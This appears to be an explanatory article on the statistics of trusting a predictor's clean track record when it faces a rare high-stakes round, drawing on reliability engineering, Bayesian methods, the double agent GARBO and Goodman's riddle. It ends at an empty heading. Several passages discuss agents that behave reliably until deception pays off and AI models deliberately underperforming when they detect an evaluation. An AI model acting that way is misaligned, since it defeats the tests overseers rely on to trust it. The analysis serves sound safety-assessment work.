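# Detecting when a reliable predictor stops being reliable at a critical moment

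## The basic notions: track records, regime switches and critical rounds

Detecting when a reliable predictor stops being reliable is a problem in statistics and decision theory. The predictor is sequential, meaning it is a rule or system that issues a prediction each round, usually before anyone has seen the outcome. Examples include a weather service, a credit model, an agent reporting to a spymaster, and a language model that answers questions all day. People rely on such predictors because of their track records, the past predictions together with the outcomes that followed. The problem is hardest when the predictor goes wrong on an occasion that matters far more than the ordinary ones, because a long run of success may come almost entirely from occasions that mattered little.

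The best-known illustration comes from Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), in which a man feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. By then the chicken had more evidence than ever that the man's arrival meant food. Russell used the case to separate the psychological fact that repetition makes animals and people expect more of the same from the question of whether repetition gives them any good reason to.

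Russell thought that a track record does give some reason to expect a pattern to continue. According to his chapter *On Induction* (Standard Ebooks), the more often A has come with B, and never without it, the more probable it is that they will come together next time. Enough such cases bring that probability as close to certainty as one likes, but it never reaches certainty, because there is sometimes "a failure at the last". Russell added that a probability is always relative to some body of data, and that further data can change it greatly. Someone who has seen only white swans may reasonably expect the next one to be white, but should expect it less on learning that colour varies a good deal within many species. Likewise, a chicken that knew why farmers keep chickens would have drawn a different conclusion from the same feedings.

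### Rounds, errors and stakes

Number the rounds t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In round t the predictor issues a prediction, the outcome follows, and the comparison gives an error ℓ_t between 0 (right) and 1 (wrong). Each round also has stakes s_t, the weight that an error on that round carries. The stakes-weighted loss over T rounds is

L = s₁ℓ₁ + s₂ℓ₂ + … + s_Tℓ_T.

Accuracy and stakes-weighted loss can rank two predictors in opposite orders. Over 1,000 rounds with stakes of 1 and one round with stakes of 1,000, a predictor that errs on ten of the low-stakes rounds has an accuracy of 99.0 per cent and a loss of 10. A predictor that errs only on the high-stakes round has a higher accuracy, 99.9 per cent, but a loss of 1,000.

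For some predictors, the error is hard to define. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, treats each exchange with a language model as a record of the prompt, the response and any feedback that followed, and reduces that record to a single score for the property of interest, such as correctness or safety. The sequence of scores then serves as the sequence of errors.

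### What counts as a regime switch

A regime switch is a lasting change, starting at some round, in how a predictor's outputs relate to the truth. In the simplest model, which Xie takes from the literature on change-point detection, the scores follow one probability distribution before an unknown time κ and another after it. Xie thinks a looser version fits language models better, in which the distribution of the next score given everything so far changes at κ and may keep changing afterwards.

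Outliers, gradual drift and bad luck can all look like a switch. An outlier is one bad round, after which the old behaviour resumes, as when a weather service misses a single freak storm. Gradual drift has no κ. If the failure rate rises slowly from one in 1,000 to one in 100 over several years, any date given for the change is a convention. Bad luck can produce a cluster of failures even when the failure rate is constant. A predictor that fails at a steady rate of one in 1,000 has about an 8 per cent chance of failing three or more times in the next 1,000 rounds, and an observer who sees those failures will be tempted to think that the predictor has changed.

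Nobody can tell these apart using only the first bad round. Later rounds reveal the difference, but that helps little if the first bad round was the critical one.

### Where switches come from

A predictor's reliability can change because the world changes or because somebody changes the predictor, by retraining it or replacing a component. For example, a credit model fitted in a boom gives an applicant the same score after a crash, but applicants with that score now default more often. Xie lists both kinds of change for deployed language models: shifts in the mix of prompts and users, changes in the documents that a system retrieves, and updates to the model itself.

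A switch can also occur when neither the predictor nor the right answers have changed, because the predictor meets a situation in which it would always have failed. This is conditional behaviour, and the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996 is a well-documented case. The rocket's inertial reference system, which computed its attitude and movement for the main computer to steer by, had been taken almost unchanged from Ariane 4. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), one part of the system's software was useful only before lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds afterwards. That part handled a variable related to horizontal velocity and had no protection against values above a certain limit. Ariane 4's trajectory kept the variable below the limit, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster, and the variable exceeded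 it. The back-up unit shut down 36.7 seconds into the flight sequence, and the active unit, which had identical hardware and software, shut down about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer then treated the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket broke up.

The unit had worked on every Ariane 4 flight, but none of those flights had given it the kind of input that made it fail on Ariane 5. The Inquiry Board saw "a definite risk" in treating previous use on Ariane 4 as validation. It found that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault.

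That last finding suggests a practical way to tell the sources apart. If the predictor has conditional behaviour, someone who thinks of the right input can find the failure in advance. If somebody has changed the predictor, running the old and new versions on the same inputs may reveal the change. If the world has changed, the same inputs now have different correct answers, and only new outcomes will show this.

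The labels depend on what counts as part of the predictor. For Russell's chicken, the man's arrival stopped predicting food on the last day, which looks like a change in the world. But if the man had always meant to kill the chicken at a certain weight, his policy never changed, and the chicken had seen only one branch of it.

### Critical rounds and what makes them coincide with failure

A critical round is a round whose outcome matters as much as a large share of the other rounds combined. In the example above, the round with stakes of 1,000 is critical because its stakes equal those of all the other rounds combined. How worrying a possible switch at a critical round is depends heavily on why it might happen then.

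A regime switch may coincide with a critical round by chance. Suppose that a switch begins on one round in 1,000, that one round in 1,000 is critical, and that the two are independent. They then coincide once in a million rounds. They are not independent if the switch and the high stakes share a cause. For example, a flood that makes a river gauge's reading a matter of life and death may also sweep the gauge away. If every such flood does so, the switch and the critical round coincide once in 1,000 rounds, although each is as frequent as before. The gauge's record in dry weather is no evidence of whether this will happen. The chicken's case is more extreme, because the same event falsified its expectation and made the day critical.

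In the remaining case, the predictor, or whoever controls it, makes the switch in response to the importance of the round or to some sign of it. MI5's *Agent GARBO* describes Juan Pujol, a double agent whom the Germans believed to be running a network of spies in Britain. All 27 of his sub-agents were fictitious. From the beginning, MI5 wanted to build up German confidence in its double agents until the Allies could use them for military deception. In November 1942, GARBO sent a true report of a convoy bound for the landings in North Africa. His letter was postmarked well before the landings but timed to arrive too late to be useful. The Germans replied that his last reports were "magnificent". On 9 June 1944, three days after the Normandy landings, he reported that Normandy was a diversion and that the main attack would come in the Pas de Calais. The German command kept two armoured and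 19 infantry divisions there through July and August.

GARBO's accurate reports did the Allies almost no harm, and they made the one message that mattered believable. Economists have studied this pattern for decades. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models an agent with uncertain motives who earns trust by being reliably useful, and describes when such an agent gains by exploiting that trust. *Honestly Dishonest*, a later paper on persuasion, summarises the model as showing that even an enemy can be truthful in order to seem a friend.

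*Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) shows how little can be learned from early good behaviour. In its model, an informed adviser meets a decision-maker, who may have a hidden bias, over a fixed series of periods, each with its share of the total stakes. If the decision-maker acts on the bias, the adviser stops providing information, so a biased decision-maker has reason to behave well while larger stakes lie ahead. One example has ten periods, a large possible bias and a 90 per cent prior probability of bias. Under the paper's formulas, the stakes then grow fourfold each period, so the last period carries 75 per cent of the total and the first six together carry about 0.4 per cent. A biased decision-maker always acts as an unbiased one would in those six periods, so observing them leaves the probability of bias at 90 per cent.

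Good behaviour is sometimes informative, however. *Intelligence Breakthroughs* (Bils, Judd and Smith, 2024) analyses a game in which a spy may or may not have learned to read a target's messages, and a spy who has sometimes strikes and sometimes lies low. A quiet round, one without a strike, is therefore evidence that nobody is listening. If the target starts at even odds and a listening spy would strike with probability 0.3, one quiet round lowers the suspicion to about 0.41 by Bayes' rule. But as suspicion falls, the target writes more openly, which makes striking more rewarding. Once suspicion drops below a threshold, the target is wholly honest and a listening spy strikes for certain, so misplaced trust is most dangerous when the target trusts completely.

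These results concern strategic players who can anticipate the stakes. They apply to a predictor only if something in it can respond to the importance of a round, so they do not apply to a river gauge.

### Tools for weighing a record

To introduce the statistical tools, we compare two hypotheses: the predictor is sound, or it is degraded. We assume that a sound predictor fails with probability 1 in 1,000 on each round and a degraded one with probability 1 in 10, independently of other rounds.

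The likelihood ratio is the probability of an outcome if the predictor is degraded, divided by its probability if the predictor is still reliable. It is 100 for a failure (0.1 against 0.001) and about 0.90 for a success (0.9 against 0.999). Ratios from successive rounds multiply, so one failure outweighs 44 successes.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio per observation, taken with the true distribution in the numerator. With these numbers, if the predictor is degraded, each round adds 0.37 on average, in natural logarithms, to the evidence that it is degraded. Evidence that a sound predictor is sound accumulates more slowly, at an average of 0.10 per round.

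A stopping time is a time fixed by a rule that uses only what an observer has seen so far. "Stop at the third failure" defines one, but "stop on the last round before the switch" does not, because the observer cannot know during that round that the switch comes next. The time at which any monitoring system raises its alarm is a stopping time.

Exchangeability is the assumption that the order of the rounds carries no information. If ten exchangeable rounds contain exactly one failure, the chance that it came in the last round is one in ten. Much of people's confidence in track records rests on this assumption, and a regime switch violates it. Xie considers the assumption hard to justify for deployed language models, because users adapt to earlier answers, tools create feedback loops and updates change the responses.

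The remaining tools treat evidence as money won by betting. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) defines an e-value as a nonnegative random quantity whose mean is at most one if the null hypothesis is true. The simplest example is a likelihood ratio. Suppose a sceptic stakes £1 on a bet that returns £100 if the predictor fails this round and about 90p if it does not. If the predictor is sound, the expected return is exactly £1, so the bet is fair. If the sceptic makes a lot of money on such bets, that is evidence that the predictor is unsound.

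If the sceptic stakes all the winnings again each round, the running total is an e-process. *Betting on Bets* (2026) defines an e-process in general as a nonnegative running quantity whose value at every stopping time is an e-value. The sceptic therefore gains nothing by choosing when to quit. The null hypothesis may cover many distributions, such as every failure rate up to one in 1,000. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) describes an e-process in that setting as the minimum wealth across simultaneous betting games, one against each distribution. The £1 bet above works for the whole range, because a lower failure rate makes the £100 prize rarer.

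By Ville's inequality, if the null hypothesis is true, the chance that this wealth ever reaches 1/α times the starting stake is at most α. A sceptic who starts with £1 against a sound predictor has at most a one in 20 chance of ever holding £20, however long the betting goes on. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) recounts that Jean Ville called this the theorem of gamblers' ruin. Markov's inequality gives the same limit for one time fixed in advance, and *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) presents Ville's inequality as its extension to all times at once.

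The limit can be loose. In the example, the true chance of ever reaching £20 is under 2 per cent, because a failure usually takes the wealth well past £20. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a monitor who commits to stop by a fixed round can use a lower threshold. The monitor may lose the guarantee by watching past that round.

Ville's inequality limits the probability of falsely accusing a sound predictor. It does not guarantee that a sceptic's wealth will rise quickly once the predictor becomes unreliable, and after a long good record it may rise slowly. A sceptic who has bet against the predictor in each of 10,000 rounds without a failure has lost so much that it would take 227 failures in a row to win back the original pound. Methods for detecting a change therefore have to start new bets along the way.

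### The running example

Suppose a predictor has completed 10,000 rounds without a failure, 10 of them high-stakes, and someone must decide whether to rely on it in the next round, which is critical. If regime switches coincide with high stakes only by chance, all 10,000 rounds are relevant to the decision. If the two share a cause, most of the relevant evidence comes from the 10 high-stakes rounds. If high stakes trigger the switch, the stakes may have been too low to trigger it even in those 10 rounds.

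The decision raises two questions. The first is what can be inferred from the track record, and under which assumptions about future rounds. The second is how soon an observer could know that the predictor had changed, given that any monitor sensitive enough to be useful will sometimes give false alarms. If the predictor changes on the critical round itself, its first failure is also the one with serious consequences, and a monitor that uses only past outcomes will have had no evidence of the change.

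## What a clean record supports by statistics alone

Inferring "it will not fail next time" from "it has never failed" assumes that the rounds are exchangeable, that the next round belongs to the same population as the earlier ones, that observers would have noticed any failure, and that nobody selected this record because it was clean. Statistical methods use these premises to quantify the risk of failure, but a clean record does little to test them. For instance, a record with no failures has no pattern that could show whether the order of the rounds matters.

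### Laplace's rule of succession

Suppose that a predictor succeeds with the same unknown probability q on every round, independently, and that before any data every value of q from 0 to 1 is equally likely. For a given q, the chance of n successes in a row is qⁿ. The average of qⁿ over all values of q is 1/(n+1), and the average chance of n+1 successes in a row is 1/(n+2). Dividing one by the other gives the probability that a further success follows n successes:

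P(next round succeeds) = [1/(n+2)] / [1/(n+1)] = (n+1)/(n+2).

Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of success on the next trial at (r+1)/(m+2) after r successes in m trials (Zabell, 1989). After n trials with no failures, the chance of failure on the next is therefore 1/(n+2), which is about one in 10,000 after 10,000 trials and one in 12 after ten.

Exchangeability supplies only part of this result. Bruno de Finetti's theorem, which Zabell restates in another paper, shows that an infinite exchangeable sequence of successes and failures behaves as if someone had drawn q from some distribution and then left it fixed. The theorem doesn't specify that distribution, so Laplace's choice of a uniform one is a further assumption. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) discusses an awkward consequence of Laplace's rule, which gives probability zero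 to the claim that every future case will succeed, however long the record. Haldane's alternative avoids this by reserving some prior probability for a predictor that never fails. If half the prior goes there and the other half stays uniform, the chance of failure on the next round after n clean rounds drops to 1/(n+2)². After ten clean rounds, that is one in 144, compared with one in 12 under Laplace's rule.

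The theorem also needs the sequence to be infinite. If someone shuffles eleven cards, one of them a joker, and turns them over one at a time, their order is exchangeable, but after ten cards without the joker, the eleventh is certain to be the joker. Without a prior, exchangeability guarantees only that the probability of n clean rounds followed by a failure is at most 1/(n+1). It does not limit the probability of a failure once the n clean rounds have been observed.

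### The zero-failure bound

Another approach is to ask which failure rates would have made the record surprising. If a predictor fails with probability p on each round, independently, the chance of n clean rounds is (1−p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n when n is large.

A predictor with a higher failure rate would produce such a record less than 5 per cent of the time. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the same formula at 90 per cent confidence to policies that software has learned by trial and error, and finds that about 45 failure-free episodes can certify a failure rate of at most 5 per cent.

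A claim that the failure rate has a 95 per cent probability of being below the bound needs a prior, so the bound alone does not support it. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) distinguish this kind of probability from the bound's confidence level, but find that with a uniform prior the required amount of testing differs by only one unit.

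If the record has been clean from the start, an observer can recompute the bound after every round without weakening it. For a predictor with failure rate p, the bound can be wrong only if the record is still clean on the round where the bound first drops below p, and the chance of that is at most 5 per cent.

If observers notice only some failures, the bound applies only to the failures they would notice. If they would catch half of all failures, the bound on the true rate roughly doubles. If they would never catch the kind that matters, the record gives no bound on how often it happens. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) therefore require every true failure to have some minimum chance of a reliable check when an automatic judge does most of the labelling (*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*). In their experiment with coding agents, one such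 scheme needed 896 reliable labels instead of 3,045 to reach the same standard, but it also needed 8,943 test sessions instead of 3,045.

### Ten thousand rounds or ten

In the running example, all 10,000 clean rounds give an upper bound of 0.03 per cent on the failure rate. The 10 high-stakes rounds alone give an upper bound of 26 per cent, and applying Laplace's rule to them gives a failure chance of one in 12. The second bound is more than 800 times the first, and the right one to use depends on the population the critical round belongs to.

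Reweighting the record does not solve this problem. The method of Li and colleagues allows the test tasks to differ from the tasks in later use, as long as the tester knows how much more or less common each kind of task will be. It weights each test by that ratio. In the running example, one past round in 1,000 was high-stakes and the next round certainly is, so each high-stakes round gets a weight of 1,000 and each ordinary round gets a weight of zero, which leaves only the same ten rounds as evidence. Li and colleagues add that if the failure rate could change arbitrarily from one round to the next, the problem would be "hopeless", because past rounds would carry no information about future ones.

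The 9,990 ordinary rounds are evidence about high-stakes rounds only if we assume some relation between the two failure rates. Suppose the predictor fails at most k times as often on high-stakes rounds as on ordinary ones. The 95 per cent upper bound r on the high-stakes failure rate then solves (1 − r/k)⁹⁹⁹⁰ (1 − r)¹⁰ = 0.05.

| Largest allowed ratio k | Bound on the high-stakes failure rate |
|---|---|
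| 1 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 2.7% |
| 1,000 | 14% |
| no limit | 26% |

Someone who needs the bound to be under 1 per cent therefore has to argue that k is at most about 34. The clean record cannot support this argument, because it would look the same for any k as long as both rates were low enough.

In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) call a similar link the transport assumption. They study tests of whether an AI agent can complete a dangerous task made up of several milestones, so a clean record means that the agent never succeeded. The assumption is that the agent's chance of passing a milestone is no higher in deployment than in the test, whatever has happened so far. The test does not check this. Even when the assumption holds, what the record supports depends on what happens after a failure in deployment. For example, the record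 might be ten failed attempts at each of four milestones. If every failure in deployment sends the agent back to the start, that record is enough to certify, at 97.5 per cent confidence, that the agent has at most a 1 per cent chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same record supports that guarantee for only 10 attempts.

Splitting a record by situation avoids overstating what it supports, but each situation then needs enough rounds of its own, and the critical situations usually have the fewest. *CUBICS* (2026) takes this approach for safety-relevant machine-learning components, estimating confidence separately for each situation.

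### The same limit in reliability engineering

Engineers faced this arithmetic when computers began to control aircraft. A common requirement for civil airliners was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show why such a strict requirement is reasonable. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years of flying.

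For an observer with no prior knowledge, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a t₀/(t₀+t) chance of running for another t hours without failing. It therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has, so an even chance of surviving a further billion hours requires a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years. Similarly, Laplace's rule for discrete rounds implies that after n clean rounds, the chance that the next n+1 are all clean is exactly one half.

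Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, consider a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, so testing one unit would take over a million years on average to produce one failure. Testing 10,000 units at once would still take 114 years, and budgets rarely allow more than ten units.

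They also reject two shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers remove bugs. For one experimental program, the fitted trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program was reliable enough, and that finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program, let the versions vote, and assume that they fail independently. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independence implies that two fail together about once in ten billion hours. But if they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a test lasting a century would most likely show no joint failure. The engineers would then have a clean record but would underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of about 1,000. Their mistake would be to extend an assumption beyond their data,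 which is also the danger in going from ordinary rounds to critical ones.

The one in a billion figure is still a standard, but *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that it is a target for the assurance argument, not a measurement. The paper argues that AI alignment lacks even what such an argument needs, including base rates and systems that stay the same over time.

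Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the arithmetic to safety tests of AI models. If a model produces no harmful answer to any of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, the 95 per cent upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57 per cent. This bound is useful for common harms, but the clean result does little to distinguish a rate of one in 1,000 from a rate half as large. It is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, so it moves even odds only to about 43 to 57. Kaur calculates that, with a ceiling of 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds of a given rate against one half as large if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. These figures assume that the prompts are representative of later use and roughly independent.

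### Conservative Bayesian inference

If testing alone cannot be enough, the rest has to come from evidence people had before the test. Bayesian methods can combine the two, but they normally require a complete prior distribution over failure rates, and with few or no failures the result depends heavily on the shape of that prior. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial prior. In the version that Zhao and colleagues apply to autonomous vehicles, an assessor states only the probability θ that the failure rate is at or below an engineering goal g, and the lowest failure rate any real system could have. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with these statements gives the least confidence in the claim being assessed.

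Suppose that the claim is that the failure rate is at most b, which is higher than g. After n clean rounds, the worst prior puts the probability θ exactly at g and the remainder just above b, where a clean record does least to rule it out. Confidence in the claim is then

θ(1−g)ⁿ / [θ(1−g)ⁿ + (1−θ)(1−b)ⁿ].

The benchmark is the fatality rate of American drivers in 2013, about 1.09 per 100 million miles. The ordinary zero-failure bound requires 275 million fatality-free miles to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a vehicle is at least as safe. An assessor who is already 90 per cent sure that the vehicle is 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, while one who is only 10 per cent sure needs 476 million. No amount of driving will support a claim that the vehicle is more than 100 times safer, because the assessor has said nothing about how likely lower fatality rates are.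 *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes the method in its guidance on safety arguments, and concludes that it could make the required testing feasible where prior confidence is already fairly high.

In the running example, nearly all the confidence comes from the prior. Suppose an assessor wants a failure rate of at most 1 per cent on high-stakes rounds and is 90 per cent sure, independently of the record, that the rate is no more than one in 10,000. Ten clean high-stakes rounds raise confidence in the 1 per cent bound from 90 to 90.9 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent would take 76 such rounds.

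Which prior is conservative depends on the question, and Zhao and colleagues warn that using the worst prior for one question to answer another gives results that are too optimistic. The prior in the last paragraph is the worst one for confidence in the 1 per cent bound, and it implies a 0.10 per cent chance of failure on the next round. But someone facing a critical round may care more about that chance than about the bound. The worst prior for the chance of failure puts the doubtful 10 per cent at a failure rate of about 9.5 per cent, which is high enough to be dangerous but low enough that a predictor would quite often get through ten rounds without failing. The chance of failure on the next round is then 0.38 per cent, nearly four times as high.

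The method can also account for doubt about whether a record from one place applies in another. Zhao and colleagues consider a vehicle that has driven 69 million fatality-free miles in City A and will move to City B. If the assessor is certain that the vehicle will be no less safe in City B, it needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure, it needs about 19 million clean miles in City B. At 80 per cent, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what City A required.

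The miles in City A cannot remove that last doubt, because a vehicle that was excellent in City A and poor in City B would have produced the same record. Past a certain point, more clean miles in City A even increase the number of clean miles required in City B. This is because an extremely good record is most likely to come from a vehicle that is close to perfect in City A, and under the worst-case prior, that vehicle has an unacceptable failure rate in City B. Ordinary and high-stakes rounds are like the two cities, so a longer run of ordinary successes cannot settle whether high stakes make a difference.

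Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can fail by braking needlessly or by missing a hazard. They found that if the log records each failure but not its type, assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to use the log conservatively.

### When the record is the reason for the choice

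If 1,024 people forecast ten yes-or-no events by tossing coins, on average one of them will get all ten right, since 1,024 is 2¹⁰. The chance that at least one does is 63 per cent. Someone who sees only a perfect record and applies the zero-failure bound will conclude that the forecaster's error rate is below 26 per cent, when it is actually 50 per cent.

The correction is to allow for every candidate who could have been chosen. By Boole's inequality, the chance that at least one of m bounds is wrong is no more than the sum of the separate chances. Giving each candidate an error allowance of 0.05/m therefore keeps the total at 5 per cent, and the bound for the chosen candidate becomes

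1 − (0.05/m)^(1/n).

For the perfect coin-tosser the corrected bound is 63 per cent, which is above the true error rate of 50 per cent. The correction grows with the logarithm of m, and it adds much less to the bound when the record is long. If someone picked the predictor in the running example from 20 candidates because of its record, the bound from all 10,000 rounds rises from 0.03 to 0.06 per cent, but the bound from the ten high-stakes rounds rises from 26 to 45 per cent.

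A Bayesian makes the correction with a realistic prior. If one forecaster in 1,000 is infallible and the rest toss coins, a forecaster with a perfect ten-round record has about an even chance of being infallible.

Both corrections need information that is often missing. The number m must include candidates that someone tried and dropped, and the people who know how many there were may have reason not to disclose it. Testing the chosen predictor on new rounds is safer. The uncorrected bound is valid for those rounds, and a predictor that guesses by coin toss has only a one in 1,024 chance of getting ten more right, however many candidates there were at the start.

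Selection can also happen without anyone comparing records. If people withdraw a predictor after its first failure on a critical round, every predictor still in service has a clean record on critical rounds. Out of 1,000 predictors that each have a one-in-five chance of failing any critical round, about 107 will get through ten such rounds without failing.

### What other evidence can add

Knowledge of the mechanism, knowledge of the design and deliberate high-stakes tests can each fill a different gap left by counting past successes.

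Knowing how a predictor works can justify a limit on k, the ratio between its failure rates on high-stakes and ordinary rounds. An engineer who knows how fast a current a river gauge can withstand has grounds for saying how much less reliable it will be in a flood, even if the record covers only dry weather. The remaining doubt about the mechanism then matters more than the statistics. Littlewood and Strigini suggest accounting for this doubt cautiously, by assuming that the system fails whenever a key assumption is false. If an observer is 99 per cent sure that high stakes make no difference to the predictor in the running example, the chance of failure on the critical round is then about 1.01 per cent, of which 1 percentage point comes from doubt about that assumption and only 0.01 from Laplace's rule.

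Design knowledge can support the strong prior that conservative Bayesian inference needs. Engineers build many physical structures to withstand far more stress than they will meet, so they can expect them to cope with ordinary loads. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that this works for complex software, which tends to fail on particular combinations of inputs rather than when some measurable stress gets too high. A mathematical proof can rule out whole classes of error, but it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. The rule of succession also applies to the record of a development method. If a method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, an observer with no other knowledge should still give the next one a one in 12 chance of falling short. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining such evidence helps, but not enough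 to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. They mention that designers could instead arrange the surroundings so that the software doesn't need to be that reliable. British nuclear guidelines at the time did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands.

Critical rounds are rare in real life, but testers can enlarge the sample by simulating them. Bringing the 95 per cent bound down to 1 per cent takes 299 clean tests, and bringing it down to 0.1 per cent takes 2,995. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing would take about 16 days for a system that receives one input a month, if each test takes a tenth of a second, compared with over a million years for a flight-control system that receives ten inputs a second. They caution that slower systems usually take longer to test, and that checking the answers also takes time.

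A test aimed at a suspected weakness can provide far more evidence than an ordinary prompt. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a procedure makes an unsafe system fail 90 per cent of the time and a safe one fail 10 per cent of the time. Passing once multiplies the odds that the system is safe by nine. It would take about 4,400 clean answers to ordinary prompts to raise the odds of a harm rate of one in 2,000, rather than one in 1,000, by the same factor. A procedure that breaks safe and unsafe systems equally often provides no evidence either way, however high its success rate.

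These tests count as high-stakes rounds only if the predictor responds to them as it would to the real event. A river gauge responds the same way to a staged flood as to a natural one if the water behaves the same. MI5, which wrote GARBO's reports, could easily have told a German test question from the Normandy landings, and Kaur notes that AI models can also underperform on purpose when they detect an evaluation. When a predictor can tell a test from the real event, it can produce the same test results whether or not it would fail when the stakes are high.

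## Hypotheses that fit the record equally well and then diverge

Nelson Goodman set out the new riddle of induction, the problem of choosing between hypotheses that agree on all past evidence, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He called an object grue if it has been examined before a certain time t and is green, or has not been examined before t and is blue. All the emeralds examined so far are green, and if t is still in the future, they are all grue as well. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the observations equally well, but they predict different colors, green and blue, for an emerald first examined after t.

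The grue hypothesis is a regime-switch hypothesis because the relation between being an emerald and the colour an examiner sees changes at t, even though no emerald has to change colour. The equivalent hypothesis for a predictor is that it is right in every round before t and wrong from then on.

### What the record leaves open and what it rules out

Let R be the hypothesis that the predictor in the running example stays reliable, and S the hypothesis that it switches on round 10,001. By Bayes' rule,

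P(R | record) / P(S | record) = [P(R) / P(S)] × [P(record | R) / P(record | S)].

R and S give the same probability to everything that happened in the first 10,000 rounds, so the last ratio is exactly 1. An observer who thought R was 99 times as likely as S before the first round should still think so after round 10,000. A longer record would not help distinguish them if the switch in S came correspondingly later.

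The record rules out every hypothesis on which the predictor would already have failed, and it raises the probability of all the surviving hypotheses in the same proportion. Suppose an observer starts with a 50 per cent probability that the predictor never switches, and spreads the other 50 per cent evenly over a switch on each of the first 20,000 rounds. After 10,000 rounds without a failure, half of the possible switches have been ruled out, and the probability of no switch has risen to 67 per cent. But the probability of a switch on round 10,001 has also risen, from one in 40,000 to one in 30,000.

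If the switch depends on the stakes instead of the date, most of the record may not rule out any hypotheses. Suppose the highest stakes so far were 50 and the critical round has stakes of 1,000. The observer starts out 90 per cent sure that the predictor never fails, and spreads the other 10 per cent over hypotheses that it fails whenever the stakes exceed some threshold, with the thresholds distributed evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1 and 1,000. The clean record rules out thresholds below 50, which lowers the chance of failure on the critical round from 10 to 4.6 per cent. The single round with stakes of 50 would have done this without the other 9,999, and a million more rounds at or below 50 would not change the figure.

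### Replies to Goodman

Goodman's own answer was that when two hypotheses conflict, we should prefer the one whose terms are better entrenched. "Green" is better entrenched than "grue" because people have often used "green" in successful predictions and have never used "grue". This rule counts against the hypothesis that a predictor will fail on an arbitrary date, but not against the hypothesis that it will fail when the stakes are high, because people have long used that idea successfully. Engineers expect some parts that hold under ordinary loads to break under extreme ones, and intelligence officers expect a double agent to tell the truth until lying is more useful.

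John Norton's material theory of induction holds that inductive inferences are good because of local facts, rather than any universal rule. A few emeralds are good evidence about the rest because they are all crystals of one mineral with the same kinds of impurity, and nothing in their chemistry depends on when someone first looks at them. Norton's theory handles stakes better than entrenchment does, because an observer applying it looks for whatever connects the predictor's workings to the importance of a round, such as the force of the water for a river gauge or MI5 for GARBO. But such facts can support a switch as easily as rule one out, and the theory gives no answer to an observer who doesn't know them.

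Kevin Kelly and Oliver Schulte applied formal learning theory to Goodman's riddle. The theory evaluates a method by whether it reaches the truth and how often it changes its conclusion on the way. Someone who concludes that all emeralds are green until a blue one turns up will change that conclusion at most once. Someone who concludes that all emeralds are grue may have to change twice, first when the emerald at time t is green, and again if a later one is blue. This is an argument for expecting the pattern to continue, and it doesn't depend on which words are familiar. But it counts every change of conclusion equally, so a method can meet this standard even if the pattern breaks in the critical round and the method changes its conclusion only after the disaster.

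Goodman anticipated the remaining reply, that green is simpler than grue. Let an object be bleen if it is examined before t and is blue, or if it is not examined before t and is green. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define green as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", and would find green more complicated than grue.

Ray Solomonoff's 1964 work led to a measure of simplicity that depends less on vocabulary. Each hypothesis is a computer program, and a program L bits long gets a prior weight of 2^−L. This is called the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior. The choice of programming language still matters. Any language can imitate any other, but the imitation adds a fixed number of bits. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, notes that the probabilities two such priors give a finite sequence can differ by any factor. Defenders usually reply that the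 priors converge as data accumulate, and they answer the objection that the priors can't be computed by pointing to computable approximations. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that these two answers conflict, because the approximations do not always converge.

Even in an agreed language, a simplicity prior penalises a switch tied to stakes less than a switch set for an arbitrary round. Specifying one round among 10,000 takes about 13 bits, which divides the prior weight of a dated switch by about 10,000. A switch tied to stakes instead needs a way to recognise important rounds, which a program that predicts human affairs well may already contain.

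### What a Bayesian mixture guarantees

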